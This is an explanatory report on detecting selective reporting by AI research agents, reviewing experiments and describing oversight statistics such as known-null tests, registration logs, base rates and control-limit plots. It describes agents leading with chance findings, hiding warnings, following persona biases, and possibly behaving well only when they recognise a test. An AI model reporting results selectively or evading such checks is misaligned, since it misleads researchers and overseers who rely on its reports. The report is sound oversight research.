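# Statistical detection of selective reporting by individual AI research agents

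## What selective reporting is and what traces it leaves

An AI research agent is a language model with tools and instructions that runs analyses or experiments and reports the results. Selective reporting means choosing which results to report by how they came out, without saying so. Suppose an agent evaluates an employment-support programme that has no effect on anyone. It tests six outcomes (employment, earnings, hours worked, debt, health, distress), finds one that differs between participants and non-participants with a p-value below .05, and reports only that one. Each test has a 5% chance of giving such a result by chance alone. If the six tests are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − .95⁶, or about 26%. The reader sees only one test and so takes the risk of a false positive to be 5%.

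That report is misleading because it omits the other five tests, though everything in it can be true. The data are real, the code runs, and the code produced the reported number. Statisticians call this form of selective reporting specification search, or p-hacking, which means trying several analyses of the same data and reporting one chosen for its result.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated almost exactly this case, with a simple selection rule in place of the agent. The rule took the smallest of six p-values four times in five and a random one otherwise. By their formula, a nominal 5% test then gives a false positive about 22% of the time. They also observed a real agent doing something similar with survey data on immigration and welfare. It ran the same regression on six questions and led with one because, according to its log, "it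 has the clearest negative estimate".

### The quantities in a report

An effect estimate is the agent's best figure for how much the programme changed an outcome, such as a 5-percentage-point rise in the share of people with a job. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true effect because of chance in who ended up in the sample. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of 2,000 people, half of them in the programme, where the standard error for employment comes to about 2.2 points.

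The p-value combines the two into the probability, if the true effect were zero, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. An estimate of 5 points lies 2.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about .02. By the usual convention, a result is positive (or "significant") when p is at or below .05, and null otherwise. In this trial, a positive result requires an estimate at least 4.3 points from zero. A null result does not establish that the effect is zero, since the trial may have been too small to detect a real effect.

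Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. When Gunsilius and colleagues set their simulated programme to raise employment by 6.2 points, a test fixed in advance found the effect in 78.8% of datasets. When they set the effect to 9.6 points, the test found it in 99.0%. With 500 people instead of 2,000, the standard error doubles and power for the 6.2-point effect drops to roughly 30%. Honest agents will therefore often miss real effects, and an overseer should look more closely at a long record without misses.

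The most useful fact for detecting selection is that p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 when the true effect is zero and the agent fixed its analysis in advance. This means 5% fall below .05, 1% below .01, and half above .5. Selection makes small p-values more common. Among agents that report the smallest of six independent p-values, nearly 6% report one below .01, and half report one below about .11. A much weaker preference for small p-values also distorts the distribution. Gunsilius and colleagues consider an agent that chooses between two analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. A smaller p-value therefore makes the agent more likely to report that analysis, but not certain to. When the first analysis is reported, the false-positive rate is 9.75%, almost double the nominal 5%.

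Selective reporting also exaggerates effect estimates. If only significant results reach the reader, every reported employment effect of the useless programme is at least 4.3 points in size.

### Four causes of a skewed record

People worry most that an agent intends to mislead, selecting results to make readers believe something the evidence does not support. Intent is also the hardest cause to establish, and a skewed record has other, more ordinary explanations.

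An agent may report selectively out of a habit acquired in training. Language models learn from human writing, and human scientific writing is heavily filtered. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics report only null findings in their abstracts, while over 90% highlight significant ones. A model trained on such papers could plausibly have learned to lead with a positive result. This is a guess, because the figures describe human authors and nobody has traced the habit from the training text to an agent's choices.

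Instructions are a better-documented cause, and when they lead to selective reporting, much of the responsibility lies with whoever wrote the prompt. Gunsilius and colleagues asked four agents for a "compelling" finding on data with no effects, and the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. An agent would have to run about 15 independent tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%, so the example of six outcomes is modest. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that the share of runs supporting a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions.

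Honest agents can also look selective because of luck or error. Suppose 200 honest agents each test 20 questions where the true effect is zero. Each should get one false positive on average, but about three of them will get four or more, so anyone overseeing that many agents should expect a few to look bad by chance. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misattributed numbers in the papers of AI research agents, shows that an agent can report a wrong number without having selected it. Random errors should hurt the agent's preferred conclusion as often as they help it. But if an agent rechecks its code only after a disappointing result, the errors that help its conclusion go uncorrected and bias what it reports.

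The skew can also favour null results. Reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) read the logs and code of agents doing machine-learning research and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them for negative findings, but some of the collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was a similar fault.

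An overseer can use statistics to establish that a record is skewed, but not that anyone meant it to be. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that looking at the data and then revising the analysis is enough to cause the distortion, even without a deliberate search. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents to recheck ten published papers. One published article omitted a test that had appeared in an earlier public version, and the test came out null when they reproduced it. They decline to call this selective reporting, because human authors may have had good reasons that they never wrote down, and analyses change during peer review. An agent's own account does not settle the question of intent either. The agent in the immigration example described its further regressions as a "breadth check", and then led with the clearest estimate.

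The right response still depends on the cause. An operator can quickly rewrite a bad instruction. A trained habit probably requires a different model or a standing correction, and bad luck requires more data. An agent that intended to mislead might behave well whenever it recognised a test, which we would not expect from any of the other causes.

### Why one report seldom settles the matter

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed and the other to find no association, and they restricted both to choices an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent reported a small negative association (p = .0006), and the second reported essentially no association (p = .855). Each goal was run only once, so the experiment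 shows that agents can reach an assigned conclusion through defensible choices, but not how often they do.

The two findings are more compatible than they look. On the same scale, the first agent estimated that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, and the second agent's 95% confidence interval, −0.050 to +0.060, includes that estimate. The second agent had settled on a less precise analysis, which makes a null result easier to get. A referee who saw only one of the two reports would find little to object to.

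Agents can also disagree in this way without having opposite goals. Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse the same stock-market data. For trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares accounted for 95% of the variance between their estimates. Both are reasonable ways to measure volume, so a test for selective reporting has to check whether an agent's reasonable choices keep favouring the better-looking result, which takes many reports.

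As a rough illustration, suppose half of an agent's questions involve a real effect on the main outcome, which the planned test detects with 80% power, and the other half involve no effect at all. An honest agent that reports only the planned test gets a positive result 42.5% of the time. An agent that reports the best of six independent outcomes gets one about 55.5% of the time. The selective agent is only 1.3 times as likely to produce a positive report, so a single positive report is almost no evidence of selective reporting. Over 100 reports, the selective agent would average 13 more positive results, a difference of about 2.6 times the standard deviation of the honest agent's count.

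### What counts as one agent

To look for a pattern across an agent's reports, we need reports that all come from that agent. Here, an agent means a fixed combination of model, instructions and tools. We include instructions because they can change the results as much as Bertran and colleagues found. A model told to look for something compelling is therefore a different agent from the same model told to test one stated hypothesis, and each has its own record.

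The case for including the tools is more mixed. The software around a model, called its harness, consists of the system prompt, the tools, and the rules for what the model sees. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed only how a harness shortened old material and handled stalled work. In a deliberately constrained setting, this raised the number of coding tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points between three harnesses, but that each harness had its own pattern of failures, which reappeared with both models tested. However, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three harnesses and found that swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. In the exceptions, one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and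 led by 14 with another.

All of this concerns whether code works, not what an agent leaves out of a report. Selective reporting seems closer to a pattern of failure than to a pass rate, so the safer default is to open a new record when the harness changes, and to merge records only after a comparison with plain reruns shows no difference. But each record then holds fewer results. Splitting 400 results across eight configurations leaves 50 in each, and the chance variation in each agent's rate of positive results grows almost threefold.

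Vaccaro (2026) warns in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that providers may change a model's behaviour without changing its name, and asks researchers to record the exact version and the date of access. An overseer needs the same information, because an agent's behaviour may also change while its name stays the same.

### How an agent's record differs from a human literature

Most of the statistical methods come from the study of publication bias, the tendency of significant results to be published more often than null ones. Vaccaro recounts the best-known evidence, a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original experiments, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. Those figures describe a whole field, in which authors, referees and editors all filter results. Such figures can seldom show whether one person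 reports selectively, because one person seldom publishes enough tests.

Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes 651 papers that AI agents wrote for a single project without human guidance. Agents' runs can also be logged, including the regressions they abandoned, whereas a human analyst's abandoned regressions are mostly lost. An agent can also start again from the same instructions with no memory of the first attempt, which no human can do.

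This helps only if the log is complete. Vaccaro notes that another run of an experiment on AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies, and that discarded prompts and models often leave no visible trace in the published work. If an operator runs an agent ten times and submits one report, the operator has done the selecting, and the log of that one run may show no sign of it.

Two other differences make the overseer's work harder. First, copies of an agent share its faults. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents ran on just two models, each with stable preferences for particular measures, so agreement among a hundred copies is closer to one analyst repeating an opinion than to a hundred confirmations. Comparing agents with one another will not reveal a bias that most of them share. To find it, an overseer needs an outside standard, such as a known-null task, where the true effect is made zero, for example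 by shuffling who received the treatment. Second, an agent's identity is easy to change. An operator can edit a sentence of the instructions, rename the agent and start with a clean record, whereas a human researcher's bad reputation lasts for years.

### The methods in order of access

An overseer who has only counts of positive and null results can check whether an agent finds effects more often than an honest agent would on the same questions. With effect estimates and their standard errors, the overseer can also check whether the agent's less precise studies report suspiciously large effects. Exact p-values show whether results cluster just under .05. None of these checks will catch an agent that reports its numbers faithfully and slants only its conclusions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports, for example, that one agent, when told to pick the result closest to the hypothesis,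 barely changed its estimates but reversed its conclusions.

Run logs show the analyses that an agent tried and left out, provided the overseer can get all of them. Reruns require the most from the overseer, who needs the working agent and its data and must do a full run each time. In some of the experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose its analysis as the computer took to execute it, so it makes sense to reserve reruns for agents that a less demanding check has already flagged.

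## What experiments show about how AI agents select results

In some AI research agents, the software around the model selects the results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can turn a machine learning research task into a finished paper without human help. They invented a task so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule, such as whether the number of squares is even and the fourth shape is red. The systems had to design a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

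Luo and colleagues looked for four faults: choosing easy datasets, using test data during training, choosing flattering metrics, and choosing which experiments to report by their results. They found the clearest evidence for the last. Both systems use an internal score to decide which experiments to write up, and they could use results on the test set, the data held back to measure performance on new cases, when computing it. The systems favoured experiments with high test scores even when the training or validation results were weak.

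Suppose ten versions of a method all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on 1,000 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 72.2% on average, and a reader who sees only that score will mistake the extra two points for a real improvement.

The other three tests gave milder results. In one, the systems had to pick 4 of 20 datasets, knowing only a coded name and the best previous score for each. They tended to pick datasets with high previous scores, which were the easier ones, or the first few on the list. They avoided the datasets on which their own methods did well, so they do not seem to have been choosing by their own results. To check whether the systems used the test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so that a method that did not use the test data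 could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system had used it. Both sometimes invented a dataset, or used only part of the one provided, without mentioning it in the paper. Their choice of metrics was arbitrary and depended partly on the order in which the task listed them, but they did not favor metrics that made their results look better.

This evidence comes from two 2025 systems on one artificial task. The fault they share is unusually easy to fix, because a developer can keep the test results out of the internal score. The faults were much easier to spot in the logs and code than in the finished papers.

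### Instructions to find support

Without such a score, the model chooses what to report, and its instructions can strongly affect that choice. Bertran and colleagues found the gap of 34 to 66 percentage points between sceptical and confirmation-seeking instructions in 4,946 runs with four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models). The agents tested three hypotheses: that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI help makes programming tasks take longer, and that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. All agents testing the same hypothesis had to estimate the same quantity, but each could choose its own control variables, statistical model and treatment of missing data.

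The instructions came in five versions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, one described it as implausible, one asked the agent to look for supporting analyses within conventional practice, and one openly encouraged p-hacking. Agents' conclusions changed modestly when they were told what to expect and greatly when they were told to find support.

Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and reject those with invented results, the wrong target quantity or no measure of uncertainty. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs under each of the first three versions of the instructions, and 53% and 57% under the two that asked for support. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rate rose from at most 8% to more than 40%. Pressure to find support produces a lot of plainly bad work that an ordinary quality check can catch, but the instructions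 also shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about selection. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models under audit. And the support rate depends on each agent's own verdict on the hypothesis, so it reflects both the choice of analysis and the interpretation of the result. An agent could raise its support rate without selecting any estimate, just by interpreting a weak one as support. Bertran and colleagues cite work by Asher and colleagues on this kind of sycophancy, in which models tailor their conclusions to what the researcher seems to want.

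Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, explicit rules for choosing which result to report from 108 regressions on immigration and support for welfare. Under one rule, Luna had to report a particular regression if its result was negative and significant, and otherwise report the most negative alternative. Luna followed the rule exactly in every rerun. This is little evidence of what Luna would do unprompted, but an operator who writes such a rule should expect the agent to follow it.

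### Assigned political views

More worryingly, an agent might favour one side merely because its prompt gives it a point of view. Gunsilius and colleagues reran an earlier experiment that seemed to show this. It used a dataset that 42 human research teams had already analysed to find out whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The human teams' results had tended to follow their own views on immigration. AI agents assigned pro- and anti-immigration personas reproduced 72% of the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams' results. Of the agents' reports, 86% passed an independent AI review, and 78% passed with a majority of human expert reviewers.

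Gunsilius and colleagues nearly reproduced the original result when they used the same Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among agents whose work passed review, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect (12 of 17 in the original experiment), and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one (originally 9 of 17). But when they gave the same prompts to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction its persona favored. The small average difference that remained between the two groups was the opposite of what their personas would predict.

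This is good evidence that the change comes from the models. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.5 ran in the same software, and the older model still showed the effect under the new reviewers. Gunsilius and colleagues had to rebuild the data because the distributed file assigned some respondents to the wrong country, but Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly on both files. With about 40 agents per model, they could have missed a small effect. The confidence intervals include the possibility that up to 9% or 10% of the newer agents followed their persona.

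The newer models still selected results. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave Luna a more realistic request, from a team that works with groups favouring open immigration and wants "the most compelling finding" for a policy meeting. In the original run, Luna tried six survey questions and led with the clearest negative estimate, the opposite of what the team would have liked to hear. It led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 reruns, and in 11 of 20 when the prompt described a team that wanted less immigration, so the client's politics made little difference. But when Gunsilius and colleagues reran Luna on random subsets of the countries, it chose that analysis in 79 of 500 runs where the result was at least as strong as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it was weaker.

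So an agent can prefer clear results without caring which side they support. On this evidence, an overseer who checks only whether an agent's findings lean towards one political side would pass Luna.

### Requests for a compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents a request of this kind, with no side to favour, and found high false-positive rates. They simulated their employment-support programme 100 times without any effects. The data covered nine outcomes, each measured 6 and 12 months after the programme, and the agents could look at subgroups of participants. In the prompt, they asked for "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and told the agent to explain its choice and discuss the alternatives and the exploratory nature of the finding.

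If the 18 outcome measures were independent, testing each one once would give at least one false positive in about 60% of trials. The rate would be somewhat lower here because employment, hours and earnings are correlated. The agents' own reports show that they ran well over 18 tests.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | No reason for doubt in the opening* | Median number of tests counted* | Applied a correction* | Corrected p-value in the opening* |
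|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

*Among reports that led with a significant result.

A correction for multiple tests raises a p-value to allow for the number of tests behind it. The simplest, Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by that number. Opus counted the most tests but had the lowest rate of significant findings. Several hundred tests will almost always include some p-values below .05, so Opus probably passed over significant results fairly often and led with something else, which Luna hardly ever did.

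Simulated data might provoke odd behaviour, so Gunsilius and colleagues also tested Luna on data from three published experiments, about workplace wellness, mothers' labour supply and ethical shopping. They shuffled the treatment assignments in the first two and added an invented treatment to the third, so that every true effect was zero. Luna reported a significant finding in 97% of 102 datasets.

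The search produces fewer false findings when the real effect is sizeable. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, Luna led with a significant result every time, but in 12 of 99 datasets that result concerned an outcome the programme did not affect. When the effect was 9.6 points, Luna led with an unaffected outcome once.

### Whether a disclosed search is selective reporting

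These agents were arguably not reporting selectively, because selective reporting is by definition undisclosed. The team was exploring to find an idea for its next study, and it asked the agents to discuss their search. An agent that reports its best result out of 300 does not mislead anyone if it also explains that chance alone would produce one like it.

The agents differed greatly in how openly they did this. Sonnet opened 65% of its significant reports by saying that the finding failed, for instance because it did not survive a correction. Opus did so in 54% and Luna in 1%. The share of all usable reports that led with a false finding and gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening was about 83% for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. These rates seem to be a fairer measure of how often a hurried reader would be misled than the original 54% to 98%. However, they depend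 on the judgement of Sol, which read the first 800 characters of each report with the statistics hidden, and some of those reports were its own.

The reports usually include a correction further down the page, though many of Luna's do not. But no agent returned the corrected p-value as its finding, partly because of the prompt. Each agent was told to save a program that would output one p-value for the chosen test without repeating the search, which left no natural place for a correction. An overseer whose database stores only that p-value would miss the reports' warnings, however candid.

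The agents' corrections are also less dependable than they look. A standard correction requires a list of tests fixed before anyone sees the data, but the agents counted whichever tests they had run. In a reanalysis of a classic minimum-wage study, Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from .027 to .70. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the reanalysis on parts of the same data, the count ranged from 6 to 194. They also compared 49 simulated datasets that had a moderate true effect and for which Sol reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other 9. Similar evidence could therefore pass or fail depending on whether Sol made a correction.

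Disclosure seems best judged by what the intended reader will see. If an agent opens its report by stating that the finding is not significant after correction for all the tests it ran, it has not reported selectively, however many tests there were. If the warning is in an appendix and readers see only the headline result, they are misled in much the same way as if the agent had not disclosed the search. An overseer can avoid some of this by asking for the number of tests and a corrected p-value in the same record as the headline figure, and by keeping exploratory findings separate from tests planned in advance.

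### Statistical error without selection

An agent can also produce false findings because it is bad at statistics. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark that measures this with 425 tasks drawn from economics, biology and medicine. In each task, the agent receives a scientific question and a dataset, and must choose a test, compute a p-value and decide whether to reject the hypothesis of no effect. The correct answers come from running reference analyses that domain experts have checked. Some tasks contain traps that a trained statistician should notice, such as extreme outliers or observations that come in related groups.

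In one example, GPT-5.4 had to test whether a tumour's mutation count is related to its purity. A few outliers made a linear regression highly significant, while a rank-based test, which is much less sensitive to outliers, found no significant association. The agent noticed the outliers but used the linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. As described, this is a mistake in method. It would be selection if the agent had run both tests and kept the regression because of its p-value.

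Selective reporting and statistical error can look alike in an agent's record, because several of the most common mistakes make positive results more likely. For example, an agent that treats pupils in the same class as independent observations will usually get standard errors that are too small, and therefore too many significant results. If it does this on every task, its record will show an excess of positive findings even without selective reporting.

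One way to tell a faulty test from a sound one that the agent selected for its result is to run the agent's saved program, unchanged, on fresh data with no effect. Only the faulty test will still give too many false positives, because the new data had no part in the agent's choice. Gunsilius and colleagues did this with the programs that Luna had written in their simulations with true effects. On new datasets without an effect, the programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the nominal 5%. Luna's tests were sound, and the excess of significant results in its reports came from which hypotheses it chose to lead with.

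For the same reason, better statistical training may not stop agents from selecting results. Miao and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Fisher-R1, mainly by rewarding it for p-values that matched an answer key. Its largest version's success rate on P-Bench was 21% higher, in relative terms, than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. But every P-Bench task fixes the question in advance and has one right answer, so an agent gains nothing by searching for a better-looking result. A high score therefore shows competence with a given question, but not what the agent does when it can also choose the question.

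### Differences between versions and requests

The minimum-wage reanalysis shows how much the selection of results can depend on the AI model. It used data on 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania from before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Gunsilius and colleagues asked each agent for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify, then reran each agent about 3,000 times on random samples of 150 restaurants. The agent Luna had several defensible ways to measure employment, and it chose each at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result as when it did not. It also favoured counting full-time-equivalent staff excluding managers, which it did 39% of the time even when another measure gave a more significant result. Its choices therefore reflected both habit and a preference for significance. Reviewing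 models judged at least 98.5% of its analyses to be sound.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same request, declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97% of its reruns. It settled on the same analysis about 90% of the time, whether or not the result looked good. In its original run, it reported taking about 30 looks at the data and explained that choosing the smallest p-value from them would overstate the evidence. Because Sonnet sometimes recognised the famous study behind the data, Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the variable names, places and dates, and the model still declined almost every time.

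The same model led with a false significant finding in 74% of the simulated trials. The wording of the requests might explain the difference. Asking for the "most statistically compelling" result comes close to asking for p-hacking, and a model trained to refuse that may not treat a milder request for something "compelling, defensible" the same way. But the datasets and tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot establish that the wording was responsible.

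An agent's refusal of an openly improper request is therefore weak evidence about how it does its ordinary work. An overseer should test the agent with requests worded like the ones it normally receives, and test it again whenever the model changes. The persona effect disappeared between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.5, and a later version could bring it back or introduce a different preference. Queen and Zou, cited by Gunsilius and colleagues, found that most published results about language models vanish or weaken within 15 months.

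An overseer can retest for strong selection with only a few tasks. Suppose it gives each new version of an agent ten independent known-null tasks and flags the version if three or more results are significant. An agent that reports only tests planned in advance has about a 1% chance of being flagged. An agent that selects as often as Opus did in the simulated trials, the lowest rate of the four, has about a 97% chance. Weak selection is much harder to detect. The overseer would need well over a hundred such tasks to distinguish a false-positive rate of 10% from the nominal 5% with reasonable confidence, and might have to repeat the testing for the next version.

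## Comparing an agent's rate of positive results with a base rate

The base rate is the share of positive results that an honest agent should get on a given set of questions. Comparing an agent's rate with the base rate takes one line of arithmetic, so most of the effort goes into keeping a complete count of the agent's results and finding the right base rate.

### The record to keep

The overseer should register every question before the agent runs, in a log that neither the agent nor its operator can edit. An operator who runs an agent ten times and submits one report would then leave nine registered runs without a result. This works only if the operator cannot access the data before the overseer registers the question.

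Each entry should state the question's exact wording, the main outcome, the significance threshold and the direction that counts as positive. The direction affects the false positive rate. If the question is whether a programme raises employment and only significant increases count, an honest agent using the usual two-sided test gets a false positive 2.5% of the time instead of 5%. Counting significant results in both directions is also useful, because an agent like GPT-6-Luna, which preferred clear results whichever side they supported, would look less unusual in a one-sided count.

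Agents choose their own threshold for a positive result when their instructions don't state one. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, asked four agents whether any of eight candidate predictors could help forecast simulated monthly investment returns. In the 110 datasets where none could, GPT-6.1 Sol still claimed a successful forecast 16% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 34%, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 35% and GPT-6.1 Terra 44%. A conventional test that adjusted for the number of predictors gave a false positive in 8% of these datasets. The agents did not break any rule, because Liu's instructions left the standard of evidence to them.

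The log should also keep questions for which the agent never reports a result. Suppose an agent gets 30 positive results from 100 assigned questions and drops 33 of the null ones. Its rate of positive results is 30% of the questions assigned, which looks normal, but 45% of those reported, which makes it look like an agent that searches for significance. It is safer to record each question as positive, null or missing, use all assigned questions for the main comparison, and compare the agents' rates of missing results separately. Some runs will fail for innocent reasons, but an honest agent should not have many more failures than its peers on similar work.

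### Assigning questions at random

Two honest agents can have very different rates of positive results if one is given more questions that involve a real effect. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, an agent gets a positive result 42.5% of the time when half of its questions involve a real effect, but 20% when a fifth of them do.

Medical regulators have faced this problem. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a study of death rates among the patients of 1,009 English family doctors. Twelve doctors had rates high enough to raise an alarm at some point between 1993 and 1999. One was Harold Shipman, who murdered more than 200 of his patients. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explains their high rates.

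An overseer can assign questions to agents at random, which a regulator cannot do with patients and doctors. If each agent's questions are drawn at random from the same pool, the sets differ in difficulty only by chance, and the usual margin of error accounts for that. Agents that can work in only one field need a separate pool and base rate for that field. No agent or operator should be able to decline a question after seeing the data.

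The prompt wording also has to be the same for every agent being compared. In another of Liu's experiments, Sol claimed a successful forecast in 19% of datasets when told in one sentence of the prompt that success was very unlikely, and in 59% of the same datasets when told instead that earlier research had found a real signal.

Giving every agent the same questions, as Liu did, makes comparisons between agents more precise, because no agent gets an easier set. But it is expensive, since 40 agents do the same work. A compromise is to give all agents a small common set and draw the rest of each agent's questions at random.

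### The expected rate for an honest agent

An honest agent gets positive results in two ways, by detecting real effects and through false positives:

expected rate = (share of true effects × power) + (share of zero effects × .05)

If a third of the questions involve a real effect, power is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%, the expected rate of positive results is (1/3 × .80) + (2/3 × .05), or 30%. Under the same conditions, an agent that tests six independent outcomes and reports the best one would get a positive result about 46% of the time, assuming the programme can affect only the main outcome.

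The overseer can estimate power from the sample sizes and the smallest effect worth finding, but the share of true effects is usually a guess. If that share were a half instead of a third, the base rate would be 42.5%, and an agent with 45% positive results would be unremarkable. It is better to estimate the base rate directly by running the registered test, without any agent, on a random sample of the questions. A sample of 200 questions gives the rate to within about 6 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The overseer should widen the limits for judging agents to reflect this uncertainty.

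The base rate also depends on what the agents are told. Liu added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried. The table shows how often each agent claimed success with and without this sentence. The last column gives the formula's result for a pool in which a third of the datasets contain a real but weak signal, using the agent's own false-positive rate instead of .05.

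| Agent | 5% rule in the prompt | False positives | Real signals found | Overall positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | No | 34% | 74% | 47% |
| Opus | Yes | 3% | 45% | 17% |
| Sol | No | 20% | 59% | 33% |
| Sol | Yes | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Terra | No | 41% | 71% | 51% |
| Terra | Yes | 1% | 15% | 6% |

Adding the sentence to the prompts nearly eliminated false positives, but Sol and Terra then missed most of the real signals. An overseer who added such a rule and kept the old base rate would conclude that the agents had begun to hide positive results.

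### The control-limit plot

A control-limit plot shows each agent as a point, with its number of questions on the horizontal axis and its rate of positive results on the vertical. A horizontal line marks the base rate. Curved limits above and below it show how far an honest agent's rate might differ from the base rate by chance, and they narrow as the number of questions grows. David Spiegelhalter proposed this plot in 2005 for comparing hospitals. Medical statisticians call it a funnel plot, but that name more often refers to a plot of effect estimates against their standard errors.

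Suppose 40 agents have each answered 100 questions, the base rate is 30%, and one agent has 45 positive results. The standard error of an honest agent's rate is √(.30 × .70 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The agent is 15 points above the base rate, so

z = (.45 − .30) / .0458 = 3.27

An honest agent would end up at least this far from 30%, in either direction, with a probability of about .001.

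That would be strong evidence if the overseer had chosen this agent in advance, but the overseer picked it out of 40 because of its high rate. With ordinary 95% limits, we would expect two of 40 honest agents to fall outside, and the chance that at least one does is 87%. A Bonferroni correction for 40 agents lowers the threshold to .05/40, or .00125. This raises the upper limit to 44.8%, which the agent still exceeds, though it would not with one fewer positive result.

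Public ratings have gone wrong by omitting such a correction. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) discusses HealthGrades, an American company that gave hospitals one star or five if they fell outside the central 90% of the range expected by chance. About 10% to 15% of hospitals received one star, and a similar share received five. Chance alone would put 5% in each group, so between a third and a half of the hospitals singled out were probably ordinary.

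The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, which may be stricter than necessary. An overseer who is willing to check a few innocent agents could instead limit the share of alarms that are false. Spiegelhalter and colleagues did this with about 200,000 series of hospital data. They found that keeping false alarms below 10% of all alarms usually required a threshold near .001, so they adopted it. With 40 agents, the two approaches happen to give almost the same threshold.

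The strict limit makes modest selection hard to detect. If selective reporting raises an agent's rate from 30% to 40%, the overseer needs about 360 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 questions, the chance is less than 20%.

### Honest agents that differ

These calculations assume that all honest agents have the same underlying rate. In practice, some will have more power than others because they choose more precise measures or better control variables. If a third of the questions have real effects, an honest agent with 60% power would average 23% positive results, and one with 95% power would average 35%. Variation between honest agents beyond what chance would produce is called overdispersion.

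Skill at finding real effects can explain only part of the gap for the agent at 45%, because an honest agent would average 37% even with perfect power. But 45% is only 1.7 standard errors above 37%, so the count alone is not enough to dismiss an operator's claim that the agent is simply skilled. Liu's results give some reason to doubt such a claim. In the main experiment, Terra found 84% of the real signals and the conventional test found 56%. When Liu loosened the test until it gave as many false positives as Terra, the difference shrank to between 3 points in the test's favour and 11 in Terra's, depending on the method, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Terra's higher detection rate seems to have come mostly from a lower threshold for reporting a signal.

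Spiegelhalter and colleagues estimate overdispersion among hospitals by averaging their squared z-scores, and the same method works for agents. Chance alone gives an average of about 1, and an average of 2 means that the rates have twice the variance that chance would produce. Dividing each agent's z by the square root of the average corrects for overdispersion. For the agent at 45%, an average of 2 lowers z from 3.27 to 2.31 and raises the p-value to about .02. Among 40 honest agents, we would expect roughly one to be that far from the base rate, so the overseer no longer has grounds to flag this agent.

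Outliers inflate the estimate, which makes them harder to detect. If the other 39 agents vary only by chance, the agent at 45% alone raises the average from 1 to about 1.24, which lowers its own z to 2.94, inside the limit. Spiegelhalter and colleagues prevent this by Winsorizing, which means replacing the most extreme values, such as the top and bottom tenth, with the nearest remaining value.

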